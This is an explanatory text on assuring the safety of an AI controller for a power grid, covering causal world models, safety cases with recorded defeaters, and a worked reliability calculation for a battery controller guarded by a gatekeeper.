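A guard still needs a model that is right for its purpose, and good predictions alone don't show that it has one. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), a post from a research group at the University of York, explains that a model can learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions without representing what would happen if visibility changed. Safety engineers need to know what would happen, as well as the assumptions and operating limits on which a safety claim depends.

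Confusing correlation with causation could be dangerous on a power grid. Operators add reserves before storms, so old records may show more outages on days with large reserves. A model that learned only this pattern would predict fewer outages when reserves are small. A controller that used the model could then reduce reserves to prevent outages, which would make them more likely.

A structural causal model avoids this mistake by writing each quantity as a function of its causes. The storm causes both the extra reserves and the power cuts, but the reserves make power cuts less likely. An engineer can then calculate what happens if the controller changes the reserves while the weather stays the same. Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti propose using such models to trace hazards, derive safety requirements, and support probabilistic proofs and monitoring (*Structural Causal World Models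 for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, 2026).

Zou also warns that the planner, the simulator, the monitor and the safety argument may rest on different assumptions about uncertainty or acceptable risk. A shared causal model could remove those contradictions, but it would also spread any mistake to all four. The York group has illustrated its method with hazard analysis for self-driving cars. This should help engineers ask better questions, but it doesn't provide a failure rate.

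### The proposals after one trouble-free year

To compare the proposals, suppose the grid company follows one of them and then runs its controller for a year without a collapse. That year alone gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 3 × 10^-4 collapses per hour. The last column shows how much each proposal could add.

| Proposal | Physical evidence | What people settle by argument | Where it is cautious | Collapse rate it could support |
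|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model and proof | Measurements of the grid, and a year of operation | That the model omits nothing dangerous | Bounds instead of exact predictions | About 4 × 10^-7 for the next hour, if 99 percent confidence in the model is justified |
| Many theories | Data that can rule out theories | That the true theory is on the list | The most pessimistic plausible theory decides | The chosen limit, if the true theory is on the list |
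| Threat list and tests | Tests of each listed hazard | That the list is complete | Extra safeguards for the worst hazards | About 3 × 10^-4 |
| Estimates and inspections | Records of similar systems | That those systems are similar enough | No promise beyond the records | About 3 × 10^-4, or lower if similar controllers have a long record |
| Simple guards | A year in which the guard was never needed, and 300 tests of the guard | That the tests resemble real emergencies | The guard assumes the AI system will fail | About 3 × 10^-6 |

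None of the mixes reaches 10^-8 unless people accept a strong argument. The first has the lowest definite figure, but that figure comes from the worst-case Bayesian calculation, and nobody has a record of earlier grid models that would justify the 99 percent. The figure for guards depends less on opinion, because engineers can test a guard hundreds of times.

### Recording doubts in a safety case

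A company would normally present its mix of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) divide a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two. They recommend making each step deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true.

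Writing out the argument often exposes a missing premise. For example, the fact that a relay worked in 300 tests does not imply that it will work in a storm. The company has to add a claim that the tests reproduced what a storm does to the relay, and find evidence for it. Writing out the argument also exposes doubts about the world model, because every assumption behind the proof appears as a claim that someone has to support.

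Safety engineers call a recorded doubt a defeater. For example, an assessor might write that the model leaves out ice on the power lines. The company can answer the doubt with evidence, change the design or openly accept the remaining risk, but it should not delete the doubt. If the grid later behaves unexpectedly, engineers can use the record to see which claims are affected.

### A safety case for a grid controller

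Suppose the company postpones giving the AI controller full control and lets it operate only a group of batteries. The batteries can supply or absorb at most 400 megawatts, so the largest sudden change is 800 megawatts, from full charging to full discharging. The grid already keeps enough reserves to survive the sudden loss of a 1,000-megawatt power station. A gatekeeper checks each command against a conservative model of the grid, and the grid can still automatically disconnect customers as a last resort.

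| Claim | Evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| The controller cannot change the balance by more than 800 megawatts at once | Battery ratings, fuses and regular inspections | Someone may connect more batteries without updating the records |
| It makes a dangerous change at most once in 10,000 hours | The gatekeeper's proof, and 30,000 hours of operation without such a change | Three and a half years may not include the worst conditions |
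| At most 1 in 100 such changes would require the disconnection of customers | 300 past failures of large power stations, none of which required it | The controller may make its mistakes at worse moments |
| Disconnection fails to prevent a collapse at most 1 time in 100 | 300 successful tests with relays and a simulated grid | The simulation may omit some kinds of collapse |

If all four claims are true, the controller causes a collapse through a sudden change at most 10^-4 × 10^-2 × 10^-2 = 10^-8 times per hour, which is the company's limit. The first claim rests mostly on physical law and inspection. The 3/n rule gives 95 percent confidence in each of the other three, so the company can be at least 85 percent confident in all three. Raising that to 97 percent would take about 50 percent more evidence for each claim.

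The argument is not yet deductive, because a collapse can also happen without a sudden change. Generators in distant parts of a grid can swing against each other every few seconds, and batteries that switched between charging and discharging at the same rhythm could make the swings grow. The company should record this possibility as a defeater. It could answer the defeater by adding and testing a device that limits how quickly and how often the batteries can reverse.

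The third claim is doubtful because a controller is more likely to make mistakes in unusual conditions, whereas power stations have mostly failed at ordinary moments. Suppose half of the controller's dangerous changes come during storms, when 1 in 10 would require disconnecting customers. Even if the figure stays at 1 in 100 the rest of the time, the average is 5.5 in 100, and the collapse rate is more than five times the limit.

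The fourth claim is the weakest. In April 2025, a blackout spread across mainland Spain and Portugal after the voltage rose too high. Relays disconnected customers as designed but could not prevent the collapse, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further. If a tenth of the serious disturbances from the AI controller were of this kind, disconnection would fail at least 1 time in 10, and the collapse rate would be about ten times the limit. Three hundred tests in a simulator that modeled only power shortages would not have revealed this.

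Without the fourth claim, the evidence supports a limit of about 10^-6 per hour, or one collapse in 114 years. To justify a limit 100 times lower, the company would need a second safeguard against high voltage, and tests that include it. Even then, the case would apply only to 400 megawatts of batteries. If the controller operated 4,000 megawatts, the 300 past failures would no longer be relevant, because no power station on the company's grid is large enough to have caused such a change.
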